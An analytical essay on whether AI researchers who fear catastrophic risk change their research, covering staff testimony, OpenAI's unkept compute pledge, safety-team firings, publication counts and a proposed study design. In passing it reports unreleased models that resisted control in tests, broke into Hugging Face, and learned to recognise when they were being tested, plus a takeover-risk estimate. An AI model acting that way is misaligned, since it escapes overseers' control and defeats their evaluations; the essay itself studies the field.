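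Critics wonder most about the researchers who train the models, believe the warnings and stay. Hardly any of them have explained that decision under their own names. Anna Wang, who worked at Google DeepMind before Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers, but she did not say what those peers work on.

Drake Thomas wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI, and that he expected many colleagues would too. Nobody is offering that trade, so he could say this without giving anything up. But Anthropic has since gone public, and employees who can sell their shares can do something similar by giving the money to safety research outside the company. If many of them do, they will have acted on their concern without changing their own research.

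### What staff say anonymously

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, which are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in some tests. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several said that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and staff with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profits first.

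Two dozen sources can show that there is a debate, but not which side has more people. Worried employees also have more reason to talk to a reporter than contented ones. The best count of named staff still comes from Pacing the Frontier, the July 2026 petition on slowing AI development. OpenAI employees provided 394 of the signatures, about a third of the total, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* by Korbak, Wang and Balesni. The signatories asked the US government to support ways of pacing development, a much smaller step than refusing to train the next model.

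One proposal is to reserve future frontier models for internal use, which would keep them away from criminals and careless customers. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, since the models that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July were unreleased. An Anthropic spokesperson similarly told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

The internal-use proposal would also leave research agendas almost unchanged. A pretraining researcher would train the same model for fewer users. Only the other proposal, to stop training, would require that researcher to work on something else. Support for it among pretraining staff would therefore be far more informative than support for internal use, but Mills doesn't break down her sources by job.

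### The argument for doing safety research there

When asked why a safety-minded person would work for them, frontier companies usually answer that studying some safety problems requires the strongest models, which these companies train. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models.

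Working inside a frontier company can let researchers do safety work that would be hard to do elsewhere. Before OpenAI fired him, Tomek Korbak investigated why the written reasoning of the company's Astra models, which safety staff read for signs of bad behaviour, had become harder to monitor. An outsider with only the finished product would have struggled to do that. Korbak and colleagues write that safety staff "see risks before anyone else".

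But their letter also contains a good counterexample. Mikita Balesni was working at Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, when he became one of the first people to notice that models had started to recognise when someone was testing them. At OpenAI's request, METR, another outside group, investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Safety researchers evidently need access to strong models. A company can give them that access without employing them, but it also decides how much they get.

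The main objection to the argument is that a company can only offer access to the strongest models by building them. It has to raise money, sell products and keep up with its rivals, who then try to keep up with it, and all of this leaves less time for safety research everywhere. An invented example gives a sense of the trade-off. Suppose that 100 people work on safety and that dangerous AI is ten years away, so they have 1,000 researcher-years to prepare. Now suppose that 30 of them join a frontier company, where access makes each of them twice as productive, but that the company's existence brings the danger forward to eight years:

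(30 × 2 + 70) × 8 = 1,040 researcher-years

That is slightly better than staying outside. If the danger arrives after seven years instead, the total falls to 910 and everybody would have done better without the company. Only the 30 people with access benefit from it, but all 100 lose time, as does any government trying to write rules.

This understates the case for access if some problems can't be studied at all on weaker models, because the outsiders' years would then be worth little. It also understates the case for joining if the company would exist without the 30, because their decision would then hardly affect the timing.

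This does little to justify working on pretraining. Safety researchers need the strongest models that exist, and somebody had to build those, but that doesn't mean anyone has to build stronger ones before the safety team has finished its work on the current ones.

### A promise of 20%

The argument also assumes that the company will let its safety researchers use its resources. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had already secured.

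Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who made alignment his main research focus. Sutskever had helped to start the deep-learning boom, so this was probably the most prominent move from capabilities to safety inside a frontier company. Less famous employees may have made the same move without outsiders noticing, because a transfer between teams leaves little public record beyond an updated profile page.

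The pledge was less generous than it sounded, because it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that computing power tripled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. The pledge also did not specify how OpenAI would spread the computing over the four years, so the team could fall far behind in receiving its share without anyone being able to say when OpenAI had broken the pledge.

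The team did use its access to retrain GPT-4 in a way that outsiders couldn't at the time. In December 2023 it trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, to imitate a future in which people have to supervise machines smarter than themselves. GPT-4 did much better than the weaker model on language tasks, but fell short of its full ability.

But in May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing and had never given it close to 20%. No published account shows how much it received. Leike supported the general picture under his own name. He and Sutskever left that month, and he wrote that OpenAI should put much more of its effort into safety, security and preparing for the next models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).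 OpenAI disbanded the team and said it was spreading the work across the company.

Leike and Sutskever both still believed that safety researchers need powerful models. Leike went to Anthropic, a competitor that had them, to do similar research. Sutskever founded another competitor, Safe Superintelligence, to build his own. The company planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

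One broken promise isn't enough to judge how every company treats its safety staff, and Google DeepMind's safety team was growing quickly in the same period. But more upheaval followed at OpenAI. Gizmodo lists the departure in October 2024 of Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on AGI readiness, and the end in February 2026 of its Mission Alignment team, which seemed to be Superalignment's successor. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

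### Three dismissals

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and Balesni, two safety researchers who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

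The three give different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, says the company told him verbally that it was for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Jasmine Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had been using the inbox for recruiting with permission, had asked IT to remove it, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message, which she reported within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

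The two sides may largely agree on what happened. Korbak shared information with METR, and Jasmine Wang opened the email. They disagree about whether these were serious breaches or pretexts, and outsiders can't settle that while OpenAI keeps the details private. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the investigation. If so, it would have been easy for an employee to break a rule in good faith, or for a manager to find a rule to use against someone they wanted gone.

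An earlier case is just as hard to judge. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in 2024, linked his dismissal to a memo he had written and to his refusal to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not responded after more than a week.

Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three, the episode shows a risk in safety work that capabilities work mostly lacks. Investigating an accident with an outside auditor requires sharing sensitive information and judging how much to share. A pretraining researcher can go years without making that judgement. A worried employee considering a transfer to the safety team now has to weigh the chance that the new job would be easier to lose. The three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. People were still talking to Axios in November, but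 anonymously.

### Changing what a company does

An employee who persuades a company to delay a model may slow AI progress more than one who resigns. In the invented example above, a capabilities researcher's resignation put off a breakthrough by 53 minutes. A one-day delay at a company responsible for a tenth of the field's progress would put it off by nearly two and a half hours.

Companies have made some changes of this sort. Anthropic told Mills that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security, and OpenAI said that its new safety requirements could slow releases. In September OpenAI also held back a model more powerful than the one it had just launched. Worried staff may have caused these decisions, but so may lawyers, or executives thinking of their investors. Outsiders can't easily tell who was responsible, which is a problem for anyone who stays at a company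 to influence it, because an employee with a lot of influence looks the same to them as one with none.

Dario Amodei and Sam Altman had both called for pacing frontier AI development. Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of the nonprofit Resolution, told Reuters that their version of it amounted to "don't speed up a lot", according to The Jerusalem Post. He thinks the companies exaggerate how much they have to wait for each other.

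Christiano is trying to change a company by helping to govern it. The day after Coxon resigned, Christiano announced that he was joining the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that he was joining because OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it rose to the occasion. By November he was putting the chance of an AI takeover within a year at about 10%. He said of the labs' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

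Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, thinks this makes no sense, and asks why Christiano, if he believed it, wouldn't spend every waking hour "ripping the wires out of the walls". This is the argument from conduct again, and it fits Christiano poorly. He doesn't build OpenAI's models, and security guards would stop him before he did enough damage to matter. Wilkins also credits him with "decision-making power" at the company. He has some through the committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI, but he is a non-voting observer on the company's own board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

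A fairer test is what the committee does with him on it. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", and that standard suits board members too. If the committee blocks a release or halts a training run over his concerns, joining it will look more effective than anything else the people in the table did. OpenAI has not announced a plan to stop working on its algorithms.

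## How much of the field's research goes to safety

Safety's share of papers at the leading AI conferences rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, as we would expect if thousands of worried researchers were changing what they work on. Other counts of safety's share of AI research range from 0.04% to 16%, largely because they define safety differently. None of these counts shows who is doing the extra work.

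### The broadest count

The largest count of safety research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which defines it as work that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do, with few harmful side effects, in real-world conditions. This definition covers robustness, explainability and unwanted bias as well as alignment, but not most work on privacy. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in snow would count, even if the people who wrote it had never considered catastrophic risks from advanced AI.

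Staff first labelled a sample of articles by hand. ETO then wrote rules, many based on keywords, to predict those labels. It used the rules to train a classifier that sorted every English-language AI article in its database. ETO warns that the results are estimates and include some false positives.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of AI research. The newest data, in ETO's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024. Authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 safety articles, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. The same calculation with ETO's figures for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, so safety's share was about 3%. Some of the increase from 2% may come from rounding or changes to the database. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* counts nearly 200,000 articles on AI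 in medicine, more than three times the number on safety.

### Narrower definitions

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, counted safety papers to show how rarely they deal with racial harm, but the count is also useful here. A language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. It classed papers as safety if they were about aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems, and separated them from work on ethics, the reliability of narrow systems and general ML. A second pass removed papers in which safety was only a side issue.

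| What counts | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ethics, including fairness and privacy | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Safety only | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Safety, leaving out alignment training | 1,784 | 2.6% |
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk | 28 | 0.04% |

Leaving out alignment training, the category most likely to contain RLHF papers, makes only a modest difference. The last row matters more, because it shows that very few papers at these conferences are explicitly about the dangers that worried researchers discuss in public. The row is a little too narrow, though, since some other topics also make most sense as preparation for advanced AI. The total rises to 199 papers, or 0.3%, if we add monitoring, agent foundations, models trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, and methods for supervising systems that outperform people.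 Silva also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where researchers publish a good deal of work on such topics.

The hardest thing to judge was whether safety was a main aim of a paper. A second language model agreed with the first 85% of the time, so the totals could be off by a fair amount.

Percentages from separate studies don't reliably show how much the definition of safety affects the result, because the studies also differ in which papers they include. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used a broader definition than Silva, yet it classified only 2.8% of conference papers (2,874 of 102,329) as purely about safety. It dropped any paper that contained none of its keywords, and it had no 2025 papers from two of the biggest conferences. Sorting the same papers under both definitions is a fairer test. Silva matched 1,882 papers that the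 other study had classified as safety, and classified 27% of them as safety under the narrower definition. Most of the rest were classified as reliability or general ML.

### More papers and a larger share

*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the yearly number of safety publications had been rising since 2016. Without a total for the whole field, that doesn't show whether researchers were turning towards safety, because the field was growing too. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counted 1,206 papers at leading AI conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a topic could have grown tenfold over that decade without increasing its share of papers.

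ETO's figures by country show how different the two measures can be:

| Country | Growth in safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth in all AI articles | Safety's share over the period | Change in that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 66% | 35% | 4.5% | Up by about a quarter |
| China | 365% | 119% | 1.5% | About doubled |
| India | 1,481% | 212% | 1.2% | About five times as high |

At the ten conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, which is 38 times as many. The conferences almost tripled in size, so safety's share grew about 13-fold. Most of the increase came after 2023, when the share was still only 1.5%. It reached 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, and has kept rising in 2026.

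Part of this growth may not reflect any new interest in safety. Under Silva's rules, an attack on a language model counts as safety research, but one on a narrow image-recognition system counts as reliability research. A researcher who fooled image classifiers in 2020 and got chatbots to give bomb-making instructions in 2025 would therefore count as having moved into safety, though they may have switched only because the whole field moved to language models. This could explain a lot of the growth, since attacking, constraining and testing models made up 18% of safety papers in 2020 and 60% in 2025.

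### What companies publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares the generative AI research that five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. The researchers used a language model to identify papers on "safety and reliability". After dividing the credit for joint papers, they found that these made up 16% of the companies' research and 12% of the universities'. These figures aren't comparable with ETO's 3%, because the study's definition includes bias and hallucinations and its sample leaves out AI research that isn't about generative models.

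In ETO's own data, safety's share of research is 8% for Google, 7% for Microsoft and Meta, and 9% for IBM. IBM has the highest share of the four but isn't known for concern about human extinction. It sells AI to banks and hospitals, which gives it commercial reasons to study bias and explainability, so a high share under a broad definition of safety is weak evidence of concern about AI risk.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked only for research on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, fewer than three a month across the three companies.

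Finke's more recent *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One reader replied that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't included. Another made the more serious objection that companies seldom publish the research that makes their best models more capable.

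Publication counts can overstate the share of a company's research that goes to safety. Suppose a company carries out 900 capabilities projects and 100 safety projects, and publishes a twentieth of the first and half of the second. It will publish 45 capabilities papers and 50 safety papers, so safety will be 53% of its publications but 10% of its research. Some safety work also never becomes a paper, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, so the counts can understate safety's share too. Figures for staff or computing power would be more informative, but nobody has published even how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team got.

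### How many people work on safety

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimated in December 2022 that about 400 people worldwide were working directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, three quarters of them on technical research. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* gives a range of 200 to 1,000 for the total. By 2025, roughly 1,100 people were working on safety at organisations known for it, about 600 of them in technical research. The UCL survey team found 165,226 people who had recently published AI papers, so those 600 would be about 0.4% of the field.

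Counting only the technical staff of safety organisations gives too low a figure, because it misses professors and company researchers who work on safety elsewhere. *Mind the Gap!* found 9,634 authors whose papers in its collection were all about safety. Even if a narrower definition removed three quarters of them, there would be about four times as many authors as technical staff, so most people who write safety papers evidently don't work for a safety organisation.

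### Newcomers and switchers

The share of safety papers can rise even if no researcher changes their agenda, because new people join the field every year and some of them start in safety.

Silva's totals can show how much difference this makes. The ten conferences published 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025. Assume that the researchers of 2020 were all still active in 2025 and still published 6,946 papers a year between them, and that newcomers wrote the other 13,214. Real careers are less tidy, but the assumption keeps the arithmetic simple. Two very different histories then lead to the same total:

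| | Safety papers by researchers active in 2020 | Safety papers by newcomers | Total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody switches | 34 | 1,248 | 1,282 |
| Newcomers are no keener on safety than researchers were in 2020 | 1,217 | 65 | 1,282 |

The published share of safety research is 6.4% in both histories. In the first, 9.4% of newcomers' papers are about safety and no established researcher has changed what they work on. In the second, established researchers have moved about 17% of their other work to safety. Critics of worried researchers would be right only about the first, but the published share can't show which history happened.

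Newcomers certainly account for some of the growth, though probably not all of it, since fellowships that train people for safety research expect at least 2,000 graduates in 2026. Of the 9,634 safety-only authors in *Mind the Gap!*, 87% had just one paper in the collection. A research agenda that lasts several years usually produces more than that, so few of them had visibly made safety their main subject. But a professor who switched in 2024 or a student who had just started might have had time for only one paper, and the count can't distinguish them from someone who joined a friend's project for a month.

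Even if researchers switched to safety work, that wouldn't show that they were worried about AI risk. They might have found the problems interesting or followed their students into the field.

The total puts a rough limit on how many worried researchers have switched to safety. In the AI Impacts survey, 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If they publish as much as everyone else, each works on a single subject, and together they wrote every safety paper of 2025, then only about one in six of them (6.4 out of every 38) was working on safety. The limit is loose, because people can write a safety paper alongside their usual work or publish it elsewhere. Still, it is unlikely that most of these researchers had made safety their main subject by 2025.

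### Grants and jobs

According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the field of AI safety "barely existed" before 2017, and grants helped build it. 80,000 Hours recommends careers in this kind of work, so it has a reason to view that work favorably.

Grants from people who fear AI risk seem to have paid directly for only a small part of the growth in safety research. Open Philanthropy, by far the largest such funder, appears in the acknowledgements of about one in twenty safety papers at the three biggest ML conferences. Its indirect effect is probably larger, because a grant that trains a student also contributes to the papers the student writes years later in another job. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which follows 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that money and research attention usually arrive years apart, which makes the effect even harder to trace.

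Jobs may matter more than grants. A chatbot that follows instructions and doesn't insult customers is easier to sell, so companies hire people who know how to train one. A student who chose alignment in 2024 could have done so for the salary. Strauss and colleagues think business incentives increasingly shape what companies study, but they also blame ideas about existential risk, so they think belief has had some influence too.

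Researchers who take funding for safety work may still be motivated by concern about AI risk. Suppose a professor wins a grant for safety research and two students move onto it. One has worried about AI for years but couldn't afford to work on safety until now, while the other needed a salary and would have been just as happy with computer vision. If they write a paper together, a count of safety papers will include it once and won't show that their motives differed.

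## What study would settle the question

A study that followed the same researchers for several years could show whether they changed what they work on. Counts of safety papers can't show this because they mix newcomers with researchers who switched topics. The best people to follow are the ML researchers who signed the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk.

### Signatories and similar researchers

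For each signatory, the investigators would look for a researcher who hadn't signed but who worked in the same subfield, was about as senior, had a similar number of citations and had written about as much on safety. These people would form the comparison group. The investigators would then work out what share of each person's papers was about safety in the three years before the statement and the three years after it. Suppose they found this:

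| | Three years before | Three years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 10% | 25% | +15 points |
| Comparison group | 5% | 12% | +7 points |

The comparison group's share rose by 7 points, perhaps because of grants, jobs or the spread of chatbots, which would have influenced the signatories too. If the signatories' share would also have risen by 7 points without their concern about AI risk, that concern explains at most 15 − 7 = 8 points of their increase.

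This subtraction assumes that whatever moved the field towards safety added the same number of percentage points to everyone's share, but it might have multiplied everyone's share instead. The comparison group's share grew 2.4-fold. If the signatories' share had grown by the same factor, it would have reached 24%, leaving only 1 point to attribute to concern. Matching the groups more closely on earlier safety work would solve this, because both would then start from the same share, but there may not be enough non-signatories who had already done as much safety work as the signatories.

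An average rise of 8 points could mean that 8 in every 100 signatories switched completely to safety, or that every signatory replaced about one ordinary paper in twelve with a safety paper. Only the first is a change of research agenda, so the investigators should also count how many people made safety more than half of their work.

Small effects would be hard to detect. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 30 points, the study would need about 220 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points, and about 880 for a difference of 4. The statement had only about 350 signatories when it came out, and some of them were executives.

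The three years ended in May 2026, so the data are already available. The investigators should check again after five years, because Yoshua Bengio's main technical paper on his Scientist AI appeared in the summer of 2026, just too late to count.

Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI researchers. The closest precedent is a study of the boycott of the publisher Elsevier that began in 2012. Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, followed about 1,000 chemists and psychologists who had promised not to publish in Elsevier's journals. Within four years, 38% of those who had published anything had broken the promise. The study had no comparison group, so the other 62% may include many who wouldn't have sent Elsevier a paper anyway.

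*The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences* (Jurgens, 2026) shows that AI researchers' topics can be tracked over time. Jurgens followed 4,181 established language-processing researchers from 2015–2020 into 2021–2026. He used a language model to classify their papers by topic and checked 402 of the papers by hand. The researchers had moved towards general ML conferences, but more because publishing habits had changed than because their topics had changed. Jurgens didn't ask them what they thought about AI risk.

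### What could mislead the investigators

People who are already moving towards safety are more likely to sign a statement about it, as Roger Grosse did. Suppose the signatories' share had risen from 4% to 10% in the three years before the study, and the comparison group's from 3% to 5%. The signatories were already gaining 4 points more than the comparison group, so half of their 8-point lead might have come without any statement.

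*Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of professors who changed universities. Their output largely continued its earlier trend, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the move with growth that was already under way. The study projected each professor's earlier trend forward and compared the later output with that projection. The AI investigators could do the same, but the correction might remove some of the effect they want to measure. If someone became worried in 2019, moved towards safety in 2021 and signed in 2023, concern did change their research, but the correction would count that change as part of the trend before signing.

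Researchers can also change the wording of their papers more than the substance. Kempner (2008), in *The Chilling Effect*, surveyed 82 scientists after politicians and activists had attacked their US government health grants, many of them for research on sexual behaviour. Half said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of grant applications. "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'," one said. These scientists were hiding a topic, and an AI researcher might instead want to advertise one, but either practice could lead a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts to mislabel the work.

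To check whether researchers have only relabelled their work, investigators could give human raters the methods and results without the title, introduction or names. The raters should judge which question the experiments answer rather than which tools they use, because Bengio and Stuart Russell both took old tools into their safety work and would otherwise seem to have only relabelled it. Investigators should also report different kinds of safety work separately, since the mix has changed. According to Silva, interpretability and related attempts to understand models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025.

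Company research is a bigger problem, because much of it goes unpublished and some signatories will stop publishing. Heyman and colleagues found no publications after the pledge for 19% of their signatories, and couldn't identify another 21%.

Suppose a fifth of the AI signatories disappear from the record and the rest spend an average of 25% of their work on safety. The true average could be as low as 20%, if the missing people do no safety work, or as high as 40%, if they do only safety work. Even if no one is missing from the comparison group, the signatories' lead could be from 3 to 23 points. Leaving out everyone who stopped publishing, as Jurgens did for his own purposes, would exclude Geoffrey Hinton.

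For company staff, job records would be more useful than papers. The employees who signed Pacing the Frontier are a good group to follow because they signed only in July 2026 and include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Investigators could publish their plan now, then count how many signatories move between capabilities and safety teams. The companies would have to supply records for both the signatories and similar employees who didn't sign.

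Work that researchers turn down leaves no record to count. Kempner had to ask scientists to learn that 17% of them had dropped or decided not to renew studies. Investigators studying AI researchers would have to ask both groups what work they had refused since 2023 and why, and preferably confirm the answers with a colleague of each researcher.

The comparison group will also include worried people. If 38% of the group were worried, as in the AI Impacts survey, and they reacted to their worry as the signatories did, a true effect of 13 points would be measured as only 8. Concern could then explain more than the original calculation allowed.

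People who read the statement and refused to sign it might make a better comparison group than people who never saw it. A list of people who refused may exist for the earlier pause letter, since Struckman and Kupiec report that the Future of Life Institute approached top researchers personally weeks before publishing it. But someone can refuse to sign and still be worried, as Hinton was when he declined to sign the pause letter.

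### Asking the researchers themselves

Using a survey instead of signatures to identify worried researchers would include those who never sign anything. AI Impacts could ask participants for permission to link their answers to their later papers. An outside organisation would hold the names, and the investigators would see only each person's answers and the share of their papers that are about safety. The results would show whether researchers who put the chance of extinction at 20% change their work more than those who put it at 2%.

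If half of the 2,778 participants in 2023 had agreed, the investigators would have had about 530 people who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance and 860 who didn't. With the same spread as before, that is enough to detect a difference of about 5 points. Surveying the same people again two years later would be better, because the investigators could compare those whose worry had grown with the rest. The main weakness is that people whose work already matches their stated beliefs may be the most willing to let somebody check.

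Repeated interviews could identify projects that researchers turned down. At the first interview, a researcher would list the projects they expected to do next. A year later, the interviewer would ask what had happened to each one. This would be more reliable than asking people to remember everything they turned down, because the list would show what they had been considering.

Interviewing 100 people for an hour a year over five years would take 500 hours, which one person could manage. But asking people every year whether their work fits their beliefs may lead them to change their work. To measure this effect, the investigators could interview a randomly chosen group only at the beginning and the end.

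Neither kind of study seems to exist for AI risk. The closest thing to repeated interviews is Vael Gates's follow-up, which consisted of one email sent after five months.

### How readily scientists change topic

Scientists seldom change direction much for any reason, so the investigators shouldn't expect large changes from those who worry about AI risk. The best estimates of how readily scientists switch topics come from biomedical research. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside money for a narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children, and scientists decide whether to apply. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these decisions to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study, and concluded that the costs of switching are large.

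Myers (2019) estimated in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, an earlier summary of the work, that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million before taking on a project 30% different from their previous research. The institutes usually set aside only $2–3 million for an entire subject. Scientists who won one of these grants moved towards its subject more than equally good applicants who lost, but the effect faded after four to five years.

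Familiarity mattered much more than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists were far more likely to apply when the subject closely resembled their past work. Being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

ML researchers can probably switch topics more easily, since they don't need a new laboratory, but they don't seem to switch often either. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found that authors in five subfields generally kept to stable topics from one period to the next. Young researchers may have a good reason not to switch. According to *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2018), scientists who switched often in their first twelve years published less and received fewer citations, though this may be because struggling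 researchers are more likely to switch.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how fast scientists can switch topics when a problem is urgent and has plenty of questions they can work on. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, looked at 3.9 million active authors with at least five papers each. By the end of July 2021, 9.3% of them had published something on COVID-19. The share was 21% in public health and 1.7% in physics and astronomy.

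These figures count anyone who published at least one paper on the virus, so they measure how many people added a project. Fewer will have changed their research agenda. Over 90% of established scientists published no such paper. Among physicists the share was 98%, and it would be wrong to conclude from this that they thought the virus was harmless.

### Biologists in 1974 and physicists in the 1980s

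In July 1974 Paul Berg and other American biologists published a letter asking colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference could assess the dangers. Many scientists were unhappy with the moratorium, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, recalled that it was "universally observed". Berg is not a neutral source, since he helped organise the effort, but the US National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* gives the same account. The conference met seven months later and concluded that the research should go ahead under strict guidelines.

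Concern changed what these biologists did. But the letter named particular experiments and offered a way to resume them, so nobody had to give up a career. A count of papers in the three years before and after the pause would probably have missed the effect, because recombinant DNA research grew rapidly once the pause ended.

The physicists' case looks more like the critics' picture of AI researchers. In the mid-1980s thousands of scientists who opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan for a missile shield, pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds", in the wording reproduced by the American Physical Society. SDI was still a large research programme and not yet a working weapon, as *Discursive Choices* explains, so a shortage of willing researchers could have hurt it badly.

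By 1986, 6,500 people had signed the pledge, including 57% of the faculty at the top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The chief scientist of the programme replied that the vast majority of them worked in fields the programme didn't need. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his office reported receiving 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of that year and had money for only a tenth of them.

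The people who signed the pledge seem to have been largely different from those who wanted SDI money. In November 1985 *Physics Today*, the magazine of the American Institute of Physics, reported that 53 of the 73 physicists at the University of Illinois had signed. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty there had shown some interest in SDI contracts. A physicist who would never have applied could keep the pledge without changing their work, just as a computer vision researcher can sign a statement about superintelligence without changing theirs.

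### What each result would mean

Critics and defenders of worried researchers should agree on what they would accept before anyone sorts a single paper. Suppose they decide that the smallest lead worth caring about is 5 points, or one paper in twenty. They could then commit themselves to something like this:

| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The lead is close to zero, the margin of error rules out 5 points, and signatories refused no more projects than the comparison group | The conduct claim |
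| The lead is at least 5 points, the margin of error rules out zero, and the lead survives blind reading and a correction for earlier trends | Concern changes research |
| The lead appears in titles and abstracts but not in methods and results | Relabelling, and so the conduct claim |
| The lead opened up well before the statement | Signing changed little; only surveys or interviews could show whether earlier worry did |
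| Tenured signatories switch much more often than students with the same views | Obstacles hold worried researchers back |
| There is no lead in papers, but colleagues confirm many refused projects | Worried researchers act in ways that papers don't show |

The investigators should also report separately on signatories who did capabilities research before 2023, because they had that work to give up. If most of the signatories worked on X-rays or robot vision, a small average change would be weak evidence about the people critics have in mind. If those who had been making general-purpose models stronger kept doing so as often as similar researchers who never signed, and turned down no more projects than those researchers did, the critics would have much better evidence than they have now.
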